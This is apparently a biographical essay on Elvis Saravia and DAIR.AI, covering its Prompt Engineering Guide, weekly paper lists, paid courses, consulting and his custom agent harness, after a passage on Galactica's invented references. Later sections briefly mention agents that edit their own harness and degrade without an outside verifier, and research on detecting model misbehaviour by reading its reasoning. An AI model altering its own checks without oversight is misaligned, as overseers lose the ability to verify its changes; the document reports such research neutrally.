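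In the 2024 interview he was more defensive. He called the criticism "obviously overblown" and blamed part of it on Meta's reputation after the 2016 US election. He also gave a technical reason for the invented references. The team had set the demo's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.7 because this improved the writing. Randomness that does little harm in ordinary prose can change a word in a paper's title and produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

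The setting probably made the citations worse, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the team's tests had already shown a high error rate. Taylor also hinted at an undisclosed reason for removing the demo, which outsiders cannot assess.

ChatGPT appeared about two weeks after Galactica, and people have often compared the two. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In 2024 Taylor doubted that RLHF would have saved Galactica, given Meta's reputation, but by 2026 he considered RLHF much more important. In the AI Engineer conference talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), he called the two launches a kind of natural experiment and concluded that a good base model is not enough.

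The later view is more persuasive, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. ChatGPT also had a chat interface, which Taylor had credited with much of its success, and OpenAI did not present it as a tool for writing scientific papers. ChatGPT invented references too, but users may have forgiven this more easily in a general assistant than in a model promoted for its knowledge of the literature.

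Taylor also believes that the dispute overshadowed useful research. He describes Galactica as a pioneer in curating its training data, training on that data repeatedly and marking a space for intermediate work, though he is not a neutral judge of which model came first. Later reasoning models do generate intermediate work before they answer, but other researchers were already developing chain-of-thought prompting and scratchpads in 2022, so Galactica was one of several early attempts.

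## DAIR.AI and his work as a teacher and curator

DAIR.AI, which Saravia started as a student, now publishes the *Prompt Engineering Guide*, two weekly newsletters, paid courses and a large set of learning materials on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documents.

### How DAIR.AI began

Sources disagree about when DAIR.AI began and whether Saravia founded it alone. The earliest date is 26 July 2017, when the GitHub repository (project folder) for its website was created, according to Ecosyste.ms. This only hints at when DAIR.AI began, because people often create a repository long before they put much in it. By 2019, PyCon was describing the publication as popular and Saravia as its founder and editor. In *Become a sponsor to DAIR.AI*, a fundraising page archived in December 2021, he wrote that he had founded the community and now led it.

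Later biographies call him a co-founder, including those in Akkio's 2024 webinar announcement *Mastering Sales Forecasting with Predictive AI*, which misspells the name as "DAR.AI", and on his author page at n8n, which makes office automation software. It is unclear who else founded DAIR.AI.

*DAIR.AI Information*, from the business database Crustdata, gives 2023 as the founding year. Its date deserves little trust, because it also lists "John Doe" as chief executive and credits DAIR.AI with 502.6 million website visitors a month, a figure much more plausible for GitHub as a whole. Saravia may have started the publication alone and later formed a business with a partner, which would explain both titles and perhaps the 2023 date, but this is a guess. There is much stronger evidence that the project existed by 2019 with Saravia in charge.

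The name DAIR.AI seems to come from the slogan "Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Research, Education, and Technologies". It is easy to confuse with DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, a separate non-profit founded by Timnit Gebru. According to DAIR, Google fired Gebru in December 2020 for raising issues of discrimination. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Institute to Focus on Community-Rooted AI Research* explains that she wanted researchers to set their own agenda and to counter the influence of large technology companies. Saravia's organisation mainly explains and teaches existing research, much of which comes from those companies.

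### Talks, notebooks and lists

Saravia was teaching in person before he finished his doctorate. At PyCon he gave a tutorial of more than three hours on deep learning for NLP with PyTorch, and he had also spoken at PyCon Taiwan, RubyConf and the PyTorch Developer Conference.

By late 2021, DAIR.AI was a group of volunteers who worked mostly in the evenings and at weekends. They wrote summaries of NLP papers, kept notes from a weekly discussion group and produced an NLP newsletter, which others translated into several languages. They also wrote notebooks, which mix explanations with code the reader can run and change. DAIR.AI offered researchers ML Visuals, a set of diagrams that anyone could adapt for a paper.

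Saravia asked for a total of $150 a month to pay for services such as Zoom and Dropbox, and no one had contributed to that goal when the archived copy was made. Ecosyste.ms counted 12 sponsors in June 2025.

Other collections on GitHub contain very little original teaching. *ML YouTube Courses*, for example, is a list of lectures that universities and others have put online. DAIR.AI finds and groups them, which is useful to someone who doesn't yet know which courses exist.

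### The *Prompt Engineering Guide*

Saravia began the guide in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, according to PrometheusRoot.

Prompt engineering means designing and testing the instructions given to a language model to get better results. Suppose someone wants a model to sort tweets by emotion. A first prompt, "What is the emotion here?", might produce a paragraph of discussion. A second could list the permitted labels, ask for a single word and include a few correctly labelled tweets, one of them sarcastic. The person then runs both prompts on the same set of labelled tweets and compares the scores, because without this test they would mostly be guessing which prompt is better.

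The guide now covers more than how to word prompts. In May 2024, its one-line description on *Become a sponsor to Elvis Saravia* mentioned only prompt engineering. Two years later, the description on *DAIR.AI*, a page on a site that ranks GitHub projects, also listed context engineering, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and AI agents. Context engineering means choosing everything a model receives, including documents, earlier messages and tool results. In RAG, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. This helps with the problem that ruined Galactica's launch, because the model can cite the passages it was given, though it can still misread them.

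An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work toward a goal over several steps. Building one still requires writing instructions, but much of the work is deciding what information to give the model at each step, so the guide's wider scope makes sense.

The guide had 44,647 stars on GitHub in May 2024 and 72,809 in May 2026. If it began in December 2022, it gained about 2,600 stars a month until May 2024. Over the next two years, it gained fewer than 1,200 a month. It is still DAIR.AI's most popular project, ahead of ML YouTube Courses and ML Visuals, which had about 17,000 stars each.

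A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user adds with one click. Few people remove old ones, so the total can keep rising after most early readers have left. The total doesn't show whether anybody finished the guide or writes better prompts because of it, and it misses readers without a GitHub account. The YesPress figure of more than three million learners is even harder to interpret because the profile doesn't define "learner". It could be a count of visitors to a web page.

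### Two weekly series

Saravia's newsletter has two regular series, *Top AI Papers of the Week* and *AI Agents Weekly*. In September 2025, the agents issue came out on Saturdays and the papers issue mostly on Sundays, according to the home page of the *AI Newsletter* (2025).

Each issue of the free papers series has ten papers with short summaries, which DAIR.AI also publishes online with topic labels such as "Agents", "Memory" or "Safety". The archive, *AI Papers of the Week*, had 189 issues by 22 November 2026, about one a week since April 2023. A connector also lets readers' own AI agents search the papers.

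The home page gives a total of 3,527 papers, but 189 weekly issues of ten papers each would contain only 1,890. The total rose by 162 between issues 188 and 189, so the site must also include many papers that never appeared in a weekly list. Its slogan, "Every paper worth reading in AI", would be an exaggeration with either total.

DAIR.AI says it picks the papers by hand. The selection leans heavily toward agents. In the issue for 9–15 November 2026, nine of the ten papers were about agents, the software around them or AI systems that improve themselves, and the tenth was about touch sensors for robots. A reader who relied only on this list would get a good idea of what people who build agents are discussing, but not of AI research as a whole.

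One entry in that issue of *AI Papers of the Week* (2026) is about ReproBridge, a system from Google that addresses an old problem in machine learning. People often struggle to repeat someone else's experiment even when they have the code. ReproBridge turns one successful reproduction into a package for the next agent, with cleaned-up code, software setup instructions, scripts that start each experiment and a written guide.

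The DAIR.AI summary covers this in three sentences and also gives the main results. The researchers tested four models on 1,029 tasks from 36 papers. With the packages, the success rate rose from 76.4 to 92.6 percent, spending on the models fell by 19.7 percent, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 points. A separate program checked that the agents had run the experiments. The summary also reports that removing the code or the software setup hurt the results most.

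It omits the models' names, how the researchers chose the 36 papers, how close a result had to be to the original to count as a success, and any discussion of limitations. Some of these gaps make the result look broader than it may be. Each paper has about 29 tasks on average, and one good package can help with all of them, so the test is closer to 36 independent cases than to 1,029. ReproBridge also needs a successful reproduction to start from, so it may be of little use for the papers that are hardest to reproduce. It is also unclear whether the 19.7 percent saving accounts for the resources used in the first reproduction.

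This is a good summary for someone deciding whether to read the paper. It gives a baseline and the size of the test, which many announcements of new research leave out. Someone deciding whether to rely on the method would need more.

*AI Agents Weekly* is closer to product news. A September 2025 issue covered OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and a protocol that lets agents make payments. According to a summary by rzem.guru, the issue of 14 March 2026 concentrated on agent tools that companies were already releasing. Reletter's directory entry from the same month, titled *AI Newsletter*, lists recent issues of *AI Agents Weekly* as paid.

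### Courses and the promise to stay free

DAIR.AI offers its paid courses on its academy website. The launch announcement, *Welcome to DAIR Academy*, lists introductory and advanced courses on prompt engineering and on AI agents, an introduction to RAG, and a course on building servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Students get video lessons, projects, quizzes and a certificate, and can join live sessions. In the announcement, DAIR.AI argues that reading papers is no longer enough to keep up and that people also need practice and guidance.

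In 2021, DAIR.AI was still a volunteer project, and Saravia promised that the content on its GitHub pages would "remain free and open forever". He wanted a place for developers and educators that put inclusion and transparency first. His promise covered only the material on GitHub, so the paid courses and newsletter issues don't break it. The guide and the weekly papers are still free, but the free work now also advertises the paid work. In August 2026, for example, a banner above the weekly papers promoted a course on building apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

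Charging for some of its work probably allows DAIR.AI to keep offering the rest for free. A project with a target of $150 a month could not have paid anyone to read papers every week for more than three years. Learners who can't afford the courses can read the same kind of material for free, but they miss the exercises and feedback that the academy considers necessary.

### Building his own agent tools

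In 2026 Saravia wrote on X that he had spent six months building his own harness and orchestrator to experiment with new ideas. PulseAugur's *AI Researcher Builds Custom Orchestrator for Frontier Experiments* reproduces the start of the post. Its machine-written summary credits the work to another AI researcher, Omar Sanseviero, but the post came from Saravia's account.

An agent harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as opening a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. An orchestrator coordinates several such agents or models. For example, it can send an easy step to a cheap model and a hard one to an expensive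 model, then have a verifier check the answer.

According to the summary, Saravia believes people should own this layer because it determines what they spend, how the system makes decisions and what input the model receives. He considers ownership particularly important for work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors.

Research in his own weekly lists supports parts of this argument, most strongly the part about cost. Researchers at Berkeley and the University of Illinois found that changing the harness could alter the cost of a given task by a factor of up to 2.6, even with the same model. But the changes hardly affected accuracy, so building a harness may not lead to better answers.

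Control over a harness also matters for training, because the harness usually runs the whole loop and the training program has access only to separate requests and replies. Agent Lightning, a Microsoft system included in *The week of Aug 17* (2026), is designed to train agents despite this limit. If it works well, developers will have less need to write their own harness just to train a model.

The main argument against building a harness is maintenance. The entry on Harness Handbook in *The week of Jul 20* (2026) describes harnesses so large that finding all the files behind one behaviour is often harder than changing it. The proposed remedy is a map that lists what the harness does and links each behaviour to its code. Someone who wrote every part of a harness may not need such a map at first, but probably will after letting agents edit the code for a few months.

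Self-improvement adds another difficulty because somebody has to check whether each change helped. Agentic Harness Engineering, a method in *The week of Apr 26* (2026), requires a prediction with every edit. Suppose an agent adds a rule to run all tests before it finishes, and predicts fewer failures from untested code. If those failures don't fall, the system can undo the edit. Researchers at Google Cloud report that agents that edit their own harness without an outside check often get worse over time. Their method, GUARD, tries to prevent this without giving the agent the right answers. The verifier may therefore be the most important part for someone in Saravia's position to get right.

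His writing for businesses is more cautious about using AI everywhere. In an article for n8n, written with the company's staff, he argues that AI is slower, more expensive and less reliable than fixed rules for steps that rules can handle. For example, a model might identify what a customer wants from their email, while a fixed rule checks whether the order is less than 30 days old.

### Consulting and independence

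Saravia also sells advice to AI companies, perhaps including some whose work he covers. On his GitHub profile, last changed in August 2024, he wrote that he provides consulting services to "the top AI companies", according to Ecosyste.ms. DAIR.AI also invites sponsorships and partnerships.

This matters because company research fills much of his weekly list. At least 14 of the 20 papers in the two issues from 9 to 22 November 2026 had authors at companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These companies produce a great deal of AI research and any good list would include them, so their presence is not evidence of favouritism. The entries list the researchers' institutions, but not whether any of those institutions pays Saravia or DAIR.AI.

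He publicly mentions his consulting in general terms, and the n8n article appears on the company's own blog, but readers can't learn from either whether he has worked for the company behind a particular paper or product. A short note beside the relevant entry would solve this, even if it only identified the company as a client. The risk is probably greater in *AI Agents Weekly* than in the papers series, because its recommendations can lead directly to purchases and because readers can check a paper's results more easily than a judgement that one tool is worth trying before another.

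### AI safety

Saravia's position on AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is not clear from this work. The 2021 fundraising page and the academy's announcement are about access to education and do not discuss the dangers of AI, though one would not expect them to. The *Prompt Engineering Guide* has pages on risks, which cover practical problems in using language models, such as hostile prompts, false answers and bias.

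The weekly lists in *AI Papers of the Week* include safety research. One from late 2025 featured OpenAI's work on measuring how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Choosing a paper shows that he or DAIR.AI found it worth attention, but not that they agreed with it.

The "Safety" label is also very broad. DAIR.AI gave it to AutoRefine, a Meta method that keeps automatic code reviewers in line with real results, such as whether a change passed its tests. But it filed Safe Personal RSI under "Evaluation". That is a check on updates to a personal health assistant, intended to catch changes that make the assistant more useful but also alter what private information it reveals.
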